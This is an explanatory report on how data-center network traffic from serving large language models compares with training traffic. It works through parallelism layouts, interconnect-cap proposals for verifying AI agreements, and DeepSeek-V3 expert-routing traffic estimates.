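# How far modern large-model serving resembles training in data-center network traffic

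## How large models are spread over many chips in training and in serving

Large language models run on accelerators, chips designed for neural-network arithmetic, most of which are graphics processors (GPUs). Data centers use these chips mainly for training and serving. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a large body of text. Serving, also called inference, runs the trained model to answer users. In both cases, the largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many chips, which exchange data over a network as they compute.

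This traffic matters to people who design ways of verifying agreements on AI. An agreement might let a country serve models but forbid it to train large new ones, so the verifier, the party that checks the operator's claims, would need to tell the two uses apart. Some proposals rely on network traffic, such as an interconnect limit, which would cap the traffic between groups of accelerators on the premise that large training runs need a lot of it and serving needs little. But heavy traffic between servers, in bursts that many machines send at the same moment, can come from either use once a served model spreads over several servers, because of what the chips send each other at each stage of the work. An inspector who recorded such traffic would have good grounds to conclude that someone was training a model only if every served model fitted into a single server.

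### One training step and one served request

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token separately. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces how training such a model turns text into network packets.

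A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. Chips that hold different parts of the model send each other activations, the intermediate values that one part computes and the next part needs. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if a given parameter changed. The chips again exchange intermediate values, this time in the opposite direction. All of this traffic stays within one model replica, which is a complete running copy of the model together with all the accelerators that run it.

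A large training run keeps many replicas of the model, and each processes different text. A step commonly covers one to ten million tokens, so a replica may make several forward and backward passes and add up the gradients before it shares them. The replicas then combine their gradients in the gradient exchange. The amount of data each replica contributes grows with the size of the model, reaching 140 GB for 70 billion parameters at two bytes per gradient. Each replica then applies the same weight update in its own memory, which in the basic form of the method sends nothing over the network.

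A served request starts much smaller, as some text that a router passes to one replica. In the prefill phase the replica processes the prompt and stores keys and values, intermediate results of the attention blocks, in the so-called KV cache. In the decode phase it generates the answer token by token. Every new token takes another pass through the whole model, and the KV cache spares the chips from recomputing the earlier ones. The chips exchange activations throughout, as they do in the forward pass of training. No backward pass follows, so there are no gradients to share. (Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the KV cache across, an arrangement called prefill–decode disaggregation.)

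The phases differ in how much data goes into one message. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, give the size of the exchanged data as

M = B × S × d × b,

where B is the number of sequences in the batch, S the number of tokens the model processes per sequence, d the number of values that represent one token, and b the bytes per value. In prefill S is the length of the prompt; in decode S is 1. For a model with d = 8,192 and two bytes per value, a single prompt of 8,000 tokens gives 131 MB. A decode step for 64 simultaneous requests gives about 1 MB. Training, which processes long sequences at once, resembles prefill in this respect, while decode produces small messages in rapid succession.

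### Four ways to divide the work

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models, and its guide *Parallelism Scaling* tells operators to use several servers when one has too few GPUs to hold the model. Take a model of 70 billion parameters with 80 layers and d = 8,192, and spread it over 16 chips in two servers, or nodes, of eight chips each.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices of every layer over several chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must add these up before the next block can start. They use an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every chip with the combined result. A forward pass takes two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which makes 160 for this model. In decode, the chips perform all 160 at every step, and each step produces one token per request. Training adds two per layer in the backward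 pass. The cost model in *RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning models, has six per layer for training, on the assumption that the chips recompute the forward pass to save memory.

Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model into groups of consecutive layers. The first node might hold layers 1 to 40 and the second node layers 41 to 80. The first node sends the second only the activations from layer 40, and in training the second sends back the matching gradients.

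The operator can combine tensor and pipeline parallelism, and the choice of layout determines what traffic an inspector finds on the cable between the nodes. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment* describes tensor parallelism over all 16 GPUs as the simplest layout to launch, but one that sends every layer's all-reduce between the nodes. Red Hat's *Distributed Serving* recommends tensor parallelism over the eight GPUs inside each node and a two-stage pipeline across the nodes.

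For the decode step with 64 requests, the pipeline sends about 1 MB from the first node to the second. With tensor parallelism over 16 chips, suppose the chips carry out each all-reduce by passing data around a ring, a common method. By the formula in Avesani and colleagues, each of p chips then sends 2 × (p − 1)/p times the message size, or about 2 MB here. Over 160 all-reduces, about 315 MB crosses the node boundary in each direction, roughly 300 times what the pipeline sends for the same model, requests and chips. Better all-reduce schedules would narrow the gap somewhat, but knowing the model and the number of users is not enough to determine the traffic between servers.

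Data parallelism copies the whole model. For training, the operator sets up a second replica on another two nodes and gives it different text. After the backward passes, each chip exchanges gradients with the chip that holds the same slice of the other replica. With 140 GB of gradients spread over 16 chips, each chip sends about 8.75 GB per step. In serving, the second replica answers other users. *RPEG* therefore sets the time for data-parallel communication to zero in generation and inference and keeps the terms for tensor and pipeline parallelism. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, documents the same behavior in serving software for its Trainium chips. Each replica processes the requests the scheduler assigns to it, and the replicas have no group exchanges with each other unless they share experts (a design explained below).

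Data-parallel traffic can start before the end of a training step. In fully sharded data parallelism, a variant of the method, the chips also divide the parameters among themselves and gather the missing ones before each forward and backward pass. Avesani and colleagues put the variant's total traffic at about 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model on different chips. Experts are sub-networks that replace the single feed-forward block in a layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The chips send tokens to their experts with an all-to-all, a group exchange in which each member sends different data to each other member, and a second all-to-all brings the results back. Both exchanges happen in every MoE layer, and training repeats them in the backward pass. If the 16 chips held an MoE model and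 the router spread tokens evenly, half of what it sent out would go to the other node, because half of the experts sit there. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the amount of data also varies from batch to batch with the router's choices.

Serving software can use "data parallel" for copies that depend on one another. vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* describes a setup for DeepSeek-V3, an openly available MoE model, in which every GPU has its own copy of the attention weights and the GPUs divide the experts among themselves. vLLM calls the attention copies "data parallel". According to its *Data Parallel Deployment*, such copies must align their forward passes and synchronize at the expert layers in every pass. A copy with no requests runs empty "dummy" passes as long as any other copy is busy. At larger scale, in what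 vLLM calls wide expert parallelism, all the copies in a deployment likewise share a single set of experts. Chips that depend on one set of experts form one model replica in the sense defined above. With a dense model, however, which uses all its parameters for every token, data-parallel servers run independently.

| Form | What the chips exchange | In training | In serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within each layer, by all-reduce | Forward and backward pass | Every forward pass |
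| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between neighboring stages | Both directions | Forward only |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens and expert results, by all-to-all | Forward and backward pass | Every forward pass |
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model, usually by all-reduce | Every step | No gradient exchange |

Only the last row shows a difference in kind between training and serving. In the other rows, training sends more per token because it has a backward pass, but it does not necessarily send more per second. Avesani and colleagues work through a small model, about the size of GPT-2, with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs. On their assumed timings, the GPUs start an all-reduce of about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass, which takes twice as long for the same number of all-reduces. Machines that only do prefill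 run forward passes continuously, so on those timings they would exchange data at the faster rate.

For models small enough to fit on one chip, inference can send messages over the network more often than training does, contrary to the inspector's intuition. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) contrasts tensor-parallel inference, which exchanges data in every layer, with data-parallel training, in which each machine computes alone until the backward pass has produced gradients.

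### Scale-up and scale-out networks

Accelerators communicate over two networks. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or rack over very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The scale-out network connects servers or racks, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet. An engineering guide, *Tensor Parallelism and Pipeline Parallelism for LLM Inference*, uses servers with eight H100 GPUs as its example and lists 900 GB/s for NVLink and 50 GB/s for InfiniBand, a ratio of 18. Song and colleagues mention an H100 cluster with 400 GB/s InfiniBand, which is consistent with eight 50 GB/s links per server.

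*Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale-up network in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which is newer than the H100, connects 72 GPUs with a total bandwidth of 130 TB/s. That is about 1.8 TB/s per GPU, double the H100's figure. Scale-out links improve on a separate schedule, so the ratio of 18 may no longer hold. Other makers have built larger scale-up domains. The paper lists Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, with 384 processors, and Google's TPU v4 pod, with 4,096 chips.

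Engineers assign the forms of parallelism to different levels of these networks. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice at Meta, where training may extend over several data-center buildings. Tensor parallelism uses the fastest links because computation can rarely hide its communication delays. Data parallelism uses the outermost level because, although it moves large volumes of data, the chips can transfer much of it while they compute. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same zone, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings.

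The size of the scale-up domain determines which traffic a verifier can record. If the 16 chips in the earlier tensor-parallel example sit in two eight-GPU servers, 160 all-reduces per decode step cross the scale-out network. Inside an NVL72 rack, the same chips exchange the same data over NVLink, and a monitor on the cables between racks records none of it. Such a rack can hide training just as well. Four 16-chip replicas occupy 64 GPUs, so they could exchange their gradients entirely within the rack. Seeing no traffic between racks therefore rules out a training job that spans them, but not a smaller one inside each rack.

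A monitor inside the rack would be harder to build. Avesani and colleagues note that NVLink and similar links within a server are hard to inspect directly without specialized hardware, partly because their protocols are proprietary. RoCE v2, a common form of scale-out traffic, travels in ordinary internet packets, which standard tools can capture. Using a common packet recorder on a cluster of seven single-GPU servers, they captured this traffic and identified the bursts of gradient exchange. The scale-out network is thus the convenient place to monitor, and the traffic there depends on whether a replica fits inside one rack or server or extends into another.

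### Traffic inside a replica and traffic between replicas

The inspector recorded east-west traffic, which travels between machines inside a data center rather than to users or storage. This traffic can come from two sources, and a verifier needs to distinguish between them.

In every pass of both training and serving, the chips within a replica exchange partial results and activations and send tokens to experts. These exchanges are tightly synchronized because no chip can start the next layer until it receives the others' data. Some newer designs put the attention layers and the expert layers on separate accelerators (attention–FFN disaggregation, or AFD), which sends activations back and forth in each layer. The amount of this traffic that reaches the scale-out network depends on the layout and the hardware, and can be large.

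Training and serving differ in the traffic between replicas. Training replicas must combine their gradients repeatedly, or they would diverge into different models. Si and colleagues describe a scheme for large runs in which groups of roughly 4,000 GPUs synchronize gradients by all-reduce only at the end of each step. If a machine fails, its group drops out and the remaining groups continue to combine gradients. Replicas that serve a dense model have no gradients or similar data to combine, so if an operator switches one off, the only effect on the others is a longer queue of users.

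So the inspector cannot conclude from heavy, synchronized traffic alone that a model is being trained. She would have a much better case if she knew that the traffic ran between replicas, and that it recurred in amounts on the scale of the whole model. The trouble is that replicas carry no labels. The operator decides where one ends and the next begins, and prefill–decode disaggregation blurs even that line, since two machines may each hold a full set of weights and still send each other KV caches. Short of inspecting the software, a verifier has to infer the boundaries from things she can measure:

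- The volume of traffic, per second or per unit of computation. Si and colleagues state that inference demands less network throughput than training, and that an all-to-all in serving moves only a few megabytes at a time. They are describing Meta's own systems, and the 16-chip example shows how far the figure can move with the layout.
- The pattern, meaning which chips send to which. All-reduce and all-to-all both occur in both workloads, so recognizing the type of exchange is not enough. It may still help to know which groups of chips take part in it.
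- Timing. Training tends to repeat the same sequence of exchanges step after step, whereas in serving, as Song and colleagues put it, the exchanges depend on request lengths, the makeup of each batch and the router's choices. Decode has an iteration cadence of its own, though, with one cycle of computing and communicating per generated token.
- The number of chips that move in step. A serving replica synchronizes only its own members; a training run synchronizes all of its replicas, which can mean tens of thousands of chips.
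- Electric power. Chips draw more while they compute than while they wait, so a large job whose chips all pause together may leave a mark on the power supply, where a meter could pick it up without access to the network.

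## Calculations behind the proposal to cap traffic between groups of chips

A verifier who cannot tell where one replica ends and the next begins could impose boundaries by dividing the accelerators into pods. Chips inside a pod would exchange data at full speed, but traffic between pods would be capped. The operator would have to fit each served model into one pod, while a training run on thousands of chips would have to send its gradients between pods under the cap. The case for this interconnect limit rests largely on two estimates of traffic between pods, one from 2024 and one from 2026. Both leave out the traffic inside a pod, which the researchers expected to be heavy in serving as well as in training.

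### From fixed sets of chips to a switch on the cable

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set, meaning a small group of tightly networked chips that an operator cannot easily connect to others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe manufacturers building the limit into the hardware, so that a chip could communicate at high speed with only, for example, 128 others. They estimate that such chips would take three to five years to develop, and operators would have to replace the chips they already own. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss a later form, "verifiable cluster configuration", in which encrypted links between components could help verify which accelerators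 work together and, if regulations authorize it, limit how many can do so. They expect such a limit to leave room for inference and smaller training runs.

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, asked what a cloud company can find out about a customer's work without reading the customer's code or data. The measurements they list include bandwidth between servers, because large training jobs need a lot of it, and bandwidth within servers, because different patterns correspond to different kinds of work. In six interviews, cloud companies indicated that they often collect this sort of measurement already. But the patterns depend on the model architecture and the training algorithm, which change over time, and a customer could disguise a job with some loss of efficiency.

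Scher and Thiergart considered a more powerful adversary, a state that controls the data center and can accept training 20% more slowly to make the job look like inference. They doubted that measurements from outside would be reliable against such an operator and preferred to restrict the traffic physically. Each pod would connect to the rest of the data center through a switch with two settings, a normal one of perhaps 400 gigabits per second and a very slow one of perhaps 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s). Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the setting without anyone needing to see the code, weights or data.

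Operators could retrofit such switches to existing chips, though a state that left the agreement could remove them just as easily. The pods might also need Faraday cages, metal enclosures that block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough to let a pod join a training run. The switches were meant to make large training runs prohibitively slow, for instance 100 times slower, but were not expected to make them impossible.

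### Gradients against tokens

To find a suitable limit, Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters for which Meta has published training and serving figures. Scher and Thiergart set the pod size at 128 H100 GPUs, the number Meta used per replica for most of the training. Because this number comes from training, it is only indirect evidence of how many chips an operator would want for serving.

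At two bytes each, the gradients that a pod shares after every step of ordinary data-parallel training come to

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 810 GB,

which the authors give as 812 GB. They take a step to last 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send

812 GB / 6.2 s = 131 GB/s

and receive the same amount. This assumes that a central server collects the gradients from all pods and sends back the average, so that each pod transmits its gradients only once. In the ring exchange described earlier, each participant sends nearly twice as much. The authors chose the lower figure on purpose, because they wanted to know whether a gap would remain if they estimated low for training and high for inference.

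For serving, they count only the text that enters or leaves the pod. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify one of them. According to Meta's figures, 16 GPUs process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. Scaled up to 128 GPUs, this gives

5,000 tokens/s × (128 / 16) × 17 bits / 8 = 85,000 bytes/s,

or 85 KB/s. Generated text takes less, because decode is slower: at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, a pod would send out 17 KB/s. As a check, the authors also calculated how much text a pod reads during training. It takes in 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens every 6.2 seconds, which makes 45 KB/s. They kept the highest of these figures, 85 KB/s, and compared it with the 131 GB/s for gradients. The ratio is about 1.5 million.

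The weakest step is the scaling from 16 GPUs to 128. Scher and Thiergart call it a major source of error, since a GPU in a larger pod may process many more tokens per second, and note that there was little public data about large inference clusters. Operators also raise throughput with techniques such as quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The true inference figure could therefore be well above 85 KB/s, which they meant as an upper bound. A tenfold error would hardly matter next to a 1.5-million-fold gap, but it matters for the limit they went on to suggest.

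### From 131 GB/s to 1 Mb/s

An operator who wanted to get around the cap would replace ordinary data-parallel training with a low-communication method, in which each pod trains by itself for many steps and then shares a compressed update. Scher and Thiergart judged from published experiments, mostly on much smaller models, that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. They multiplied the two savings, which they admit is imprecise. A pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, and could do so while it computes.

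To make even low-communication training 100 times slower, the cap would have to be about 131 KB/s. The proposed cap is 125 KB/s in each direction, or 1 Mb/s. At that rate, an 8.12 GB update takes 18 hours to send, compared with about ten minutes of computation between updates. Inference needs 85 KB/s, which leaves about a third of the capacity unused. Low-communication training therefore reduces the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic from 1.5 million to about 150, and the cap uses most of that remaining difference to slow training down.

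The 1 Mb/s cap is an illustration, and according to the proposal, a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers. A model's weights take up about as much space as its gradients, so loading Llama into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. The proposal would therefore let the operator switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Gradients could also leave or enter the pod during these periods, so the verifier would need some control over what the operator sends. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest that the operator first load the weights onto a server the verifier trusts, where the verifier can check them before they enter the pod. They add that weights travel in only one direction, unlike the updates in training.

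Images and video are another difficulty, because they contain much more data than text. Scher and Thiergart thought that many pods might have to handle text alone, with extra oversight for the rest. (In a small two-server test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that image and video generation stayed below 1 MB/s, which is eight times the limit suggested in 2024.)

### The estimate for DeepSeek-R1

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also repeated the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Scher supervised their project, so it is more a continuation of the earlier work than an independent check on it.

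The gradients of this model come to 1.342 TB at two bytes each. The calculation assumes a training step of 10 seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude, so a pod sends and receives a total of 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, rounded to 10¹¹. The serving estimate uses measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which put throughput on the order of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, or lower on some hardware. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 MB/s, rounded to 10⁶ bytes per second. The rounded figure for training is 100,000 times the one for serving.

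The table compares the two estimates. It gives training traffic in only one direction for both, so the 2026 figure is half the authors' total.

| | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gradients per step | 812 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Duration of a step | 6.2 s | 10 s |
| Training traffic, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| GPUs per pod | 128 | 72 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | about 310 | 10,000 |
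| Bits per token | 17 | 16 |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Ratio | 1.5 million | about 93,000 |

Training traffic has barely changed, but inference traffic is about 17 times higher despite the smaller pod, because throughput per GPU is more than 30 times the earlier value. Some of that increase comes from the model, since an MoE model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and some presumably comes from better hardware and software.

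A factor of 93,000 is still very large, but 1.4 MB/s is about 11.5 Mb/s, more than ten times the limit suggested in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s and would let operators negotiate a higher limit if their serving requires it. By their estimate, a pod of 72 GPUs running at full throughput would exceed the top of that range.

Raising the limit also lets more training through. If low-communication methods reduced DeepSeek-R1's gradient traffic by the same factor of 10,000, a pod would need about 13 MB/s for training, only nine times what it needs for serving. A cap just above the serving traffic would then slow training about ninefold, far short of the hundredfold slowdown the 2024 proposal aimed for. Compressing the text could widen the gap again. Scher and Thiergart thought an operator could probably compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would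 reduce the serving traffic from 1.4 MB/s to below 100 KB/s.

### Traffic inside a pod

Despite these figures, inference needs a lot of bandwidth among the chips that share one copy of a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write loosely in their introduction that large-scale training requires sustained high-bandwidth communication across many GPUs and that inference requires much less traffic. They later explain that both workloads involve a lot of communication among the dozens or low hundreds of accelerators that share a copy, and that they differ in whether the copies need to exchange anything with each other. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that efficient inference takes "dozens to low-hundreds of highly connected chips".

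The narrow version of the claim leaves out traffic between servers that share a replica, which would be large for Llama. In 16-bit precision the model does not fit on a server with eight H100s, so the 16 GPUs that process 5,000 tokens per second would occupy two such servers. The text they read amounts to about 11 KB/s. If the operator puts half of the layers on each server, the first must send the second 16,384 two-byte activation values for every token. That is 164 MB/s, or about 15,000 times as much as the text. Tensor parallelism across both servers would multiply this by several hundred, as in the 16-chip example above, and bring it to tens of gigabytes per second if throughput held up, not far below the 131 GB/s for gradients. Putting the 1 Mb/s cap around each server would shut the service down, because the replica needs two servers.

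This is also why Scher and Thiergart doubted that bandwidth within servers, one of the signs listed by Heim and colleagues, could help to classify workloads. Training and inference both benefit from splitting a model over the chips of a server or pod, so the traffic there may not distinguish them. Scher and Thiergart also considered using the need for bandwidth to enforce a ban on the use of very large models. If an agreement included such a ban, the verifier could require pods of only four chips, which could not run those models efficiently.

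The case for the limit therefore depends on several assumptions, which are narrower than the general idea that serving is light on the network:

- One pod is enough to serve a model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart reckoned that around ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, and that larger groups would be considerably more efficient, up to perhaps 128 chips.
- Pods that serve users have no need of one another. The calculations provide for text going in and out, and for an occasional load of weights, but not for a regular flow of activations or KV caches between pods.
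- The forbidden activity is pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, with updates to all parameters and a run too large for one pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that the limit may not work against reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference with a little conventional training, or against methods that adjust only a small share of the weights.
- Low-communication training will not improve so much that its traffic falls to the level of text. Scher and Thiergart considered this unlikely, but expected that the limit would need revision over time.

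Scher and Thiergart had the least evidence for their assumptions about serving. They took the pod size of 128 from a training run and the throughput from a group of 16 GPUs. Both numbers are too small if operators prefer to spread one replica over several hundred chips. Scher and Thiergart proposed smaller pods for operators who want higher throughput, since fewer chips would then produce the same amount of text. Smaller pods keep the text under the cap, but they do not help if the higher throughput comes from spreading the model over more chips.

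### Pipeline parallelism between pods

The figure of 1.5 million applies to data parallelism. An operator could instead spread a single replica over many pods as a pipeline. The pods would then exchange only activations and their gradients, rather than gradients for the whole model.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the gap is much smaller in this case. A Llama token takes 17 bits as text and 16,384 × 16 bits as activations. Counting both the forward and backward passes, the pipeline moves about 31,000 times as much data as the text alone. They claim only a factor of at least 1,000.

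They then test the limit on an imagined cheat. The operator declares 128 pods of 128 H100s each, all supposedly doing inference. In fact the pods form one pipeline and train a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To save bandwidth, the operator has made the model narrow, with only 5,000 values per token between layers. At 125 KB/s the pipeline can pass on

125,000 bytes/s / (5,000 × 2 bytes) = 12.5 tokens per second.

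Even if the operator compressed the activations a hundredfold, the suggested limit would allow only 1,250 tokens per second. Llama's training run processed 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds, or 2.6 million per second, about 2,000 times faster. The limit would therefore stop this form of training too, although the margin depends on how much the operator can compress the activations.

The paper describes several ways in which the cap could become less effective at preventing training. New sparse architectures might allow much stronger compression. The number of values per token also grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so a far larger model would need only slightly more bandwidth between its stages. And an operator could declare inference on very large batches to justify a generous limit, then use the capacity to train on small ones. The paper also cites an experiment in which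 Ryabinin and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters as a pipeline over 500 Mb/s links. It concludes from this that an effective limit would probably have to be below hundreds of megabits per second.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest controlling the direction of the traffic instead of its volume. Inference sends activations only forward through the layers, so special network equipment could let data pass from the early layers to the later ones and block the gradients that training sends back. During decode, the equipment would still need to let each new token return to the first layer. They regard this idea as speculative and do not know how easily an operator could deceive such a system.

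The limit applies equally to activations from training and from serving. If an operator served Llama from two pods, with half of the layers in each, every token would require sending 32,768 bytes over the link between them. At 1 Mb/s, the two pods could process fewer than four tokens per second across all users. A single pod holding the whole model could read 40,000 tokens per second, by the paper's estimate.

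## Calculations of the traffic inside one replica of a mixture-of-experts model

The inference estimates of 85 KB/s and 1.4 MB/s leave out the traffic between chips inside a pod. DeepSeek-V3 is the best public example of this traffic in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, has published how it trained the model and how it serves it, both on the H800 (a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market). One can calculate from these details that a chip serving the model sends about as much data to other servers each second as a chip training it.

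### Routing, dispatch and combine

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, of which the first three have ordinary feed-forward blocks. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. A token reaches such a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, called its vector. The layer then handles it as follows:

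1. Routing: the router compares the token's vector u with a reference vector eᵢ for each expert i and computes a score sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ). It picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small correction that steers tokens away from overloaded experts.
2. Dispatch: the chip that holds the token sends a copy of the vector to the chips that hold the eight experts.
3. Computation: each expert transforms its copy into a new vector of the same length.
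4. Combine: the eight results travel back to the token's own chip. This chip adds them up, weighted by the scores, and adds the output of the shared expert and the original vector.

The next layer again picks eight experts, usually different ones, and cannot start processing the token until the previous layer's results arrive. Each token therefore makes 58 round trips in one pass through the model.

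The amount of data follows directly from this description:

bytes per token = L × k × d × (b₁ + b₂),

where L is the number of MoE layers, k the number of experts per token, d the length of the vector, and b₁ and b₂ the bytes per number in dispatch and combine. In training, DeepSeek dispatches in an 8-bit format and combines in a 16-bit format, so b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. The Chinese outlet 智东西 (2025) reported that DeepSeek's services use the same precision as training. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

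58 × 8 × 7,168 × (1 + 2) = 9,977,856 bytes,

or about 10 MB for every token that passes through the model. As text, the same token takes about two bytes. A pod that serves DeepSeek-V3 therefore moves about five million times as much data between its chips as it exchanges with its users, if each expert a token needs is on another chip.

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters or the total number of experts, so a model can grow by adding experts without sending more data per token, whereas its gradients grow with every parameter. Newer models may even cause less traffic per token. The simulation study *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) lists the dimensions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and six routed experts per token. If all of its layers are MoE layers and DeepSeek has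 kept the same precision, each token causes 3.2 MB of traffic.

### Sending one copy per server

The 10 MB figure assumes a separate copy for each expert. Some experts sit on the same server, and DeepSeek uses this to save scale-out bandwidth. On the H800, NVLink carries 160 GB/s between chips in a server, while InfiniBand carries 50 GB/s per chip between servers. In training, the router may therefore send a token to at most four servers. Each server receives one copy of the token's vector over InfiniBand, and the receiving chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips that hold the selected experts. On the way back, the server adds up its experts' results and returns a single vector. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a token could use up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead, because NVLink has the capacity to forward the extra copies.

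How much this saves depends on how DeepSeek spreads the experts. In training, 64 chips on eight servers share the experts of a layer. If tokens spread evenly, a token that goes to four of the eight servers finds its own server among them half of the time, so on average it has to reach 3.5 others. That makes

58 × 3.5 × 7,168 × 3 = 4.4 MB

per token in the forward pass. The backward pass repeats both exchanges with gradients instead of activations, again with one byte per number in dispatch and two in combine. Training thus sends 8.7 MB between servers for each token.

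For prefill, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 32 chips on four servers and uses the same two-stage method as in training. A token can reach at most three other servers, which limits the traffic between servers to 3.7 MB.

In decode, the chips save time by sending each copy straight to the expert's chip over InfiniBand, so grouping copies doesn't reduce traffic. In the technical report's layout, the shared expert also sits on separate chips, so each token has nine destinations and causes 11.2 MB of traffic. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English copy of a document DeepSeek published about its services, describes a later layout with 144 chips for decode. If every chip there has its own copy of the shared expert, as in the prefill layout, each token has eight destinations and causes close to the full 10 MB of traffic.

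### Traffic per second in prefill, decode and training

Converting these amounts into rates requires the number of tokens per second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which repeats figures from DeepSeek's overview, gives 73,700 input tokens per second for a prefill server and 14,800 output tokens per second for a decode server. The input figure includes tokens that never went through the experts because DeepSeek had already stored their KV cache. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens in one day were of this kind. Excluding them, a prefill server processed about 32,200 tokens per second, or 4,030 per chip. A decode server produced 1,850 per chip.

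The training rate follows from the size of the run. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip processed

14.8 × 10¹² / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) ≈ 1,540 tokens per second.

The table gives the data that each chip sends. It receives about the same amount.

| | Prefill | Decode | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip | 4,030 | 1,850 | 1,540 |
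| Data per token, one copy per expert | 10 MB | 10 MB | 20 MB |
| Resulting rate per chip | 40 GB/s | 18 GB/s | 31 GB/s |
| Data per token between servers | 3.7 MB | 10 MB | 8.7 MB |
| Resulting rate between servers, per chip | 15 GB/s | 18 GB/s | 13 GB/s |

Training sends twice as much data per token as prefill if one counts a separate copy of the token for each expert, but it also takes longer per token because of the backward pass. Between servers, where a monitor would most likely be, the traffic rates of training, prefill and decode differ by less than 40%, and decode has the highest. An inspector who knew only the average traffic per chip could not tell which of the three was running.

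The calculation is imprecise because it uses averages, over a day with busy and quiet hours for serving and over the whole run for training. If DeepSeek has the model predict several tokens ahead in decode, every wrong prediction adds traffic without adding output. The training figure may also be too low. DeepSeek reports that communication between servers took about as long as computation before it overlapped the two, but 13 GB/s would keep a 50 GB/s link busy only about a quarter of the time. Either the links run well below their nominal speed during the exchanges or the estimate misses something. These problems are unlikely to make the serving and training rates differ by anything near the factor of 93,000 or 1.5 million between gradients and text.

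Other operators have since served the same model with faster software, which increases the traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s running SGLang, an open-source serving program. At 10 MB per token, a chip in decode sends 28 GB/s. In prefill it would have to send 65 GB/s, more than a 50 GB/s link can carry, but 24 GB/s is enough if the experts sit on four servers and each server receives only one copy of each token's data. vLLM's developers report 2,200 tokens per second per chip on a cluster of H200s connected by InfiniBand, or 22 GB/s.

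The 2026 estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which shares its architecture with V3, assumed 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, each GPU would send 100 GB/s to experts on other GPUs, twice the capacity of the InfiniBand link. Only a large scale-up domain such as an NVL72 rack could carry that much traffic, and a monitor outside the rack would not detect it.

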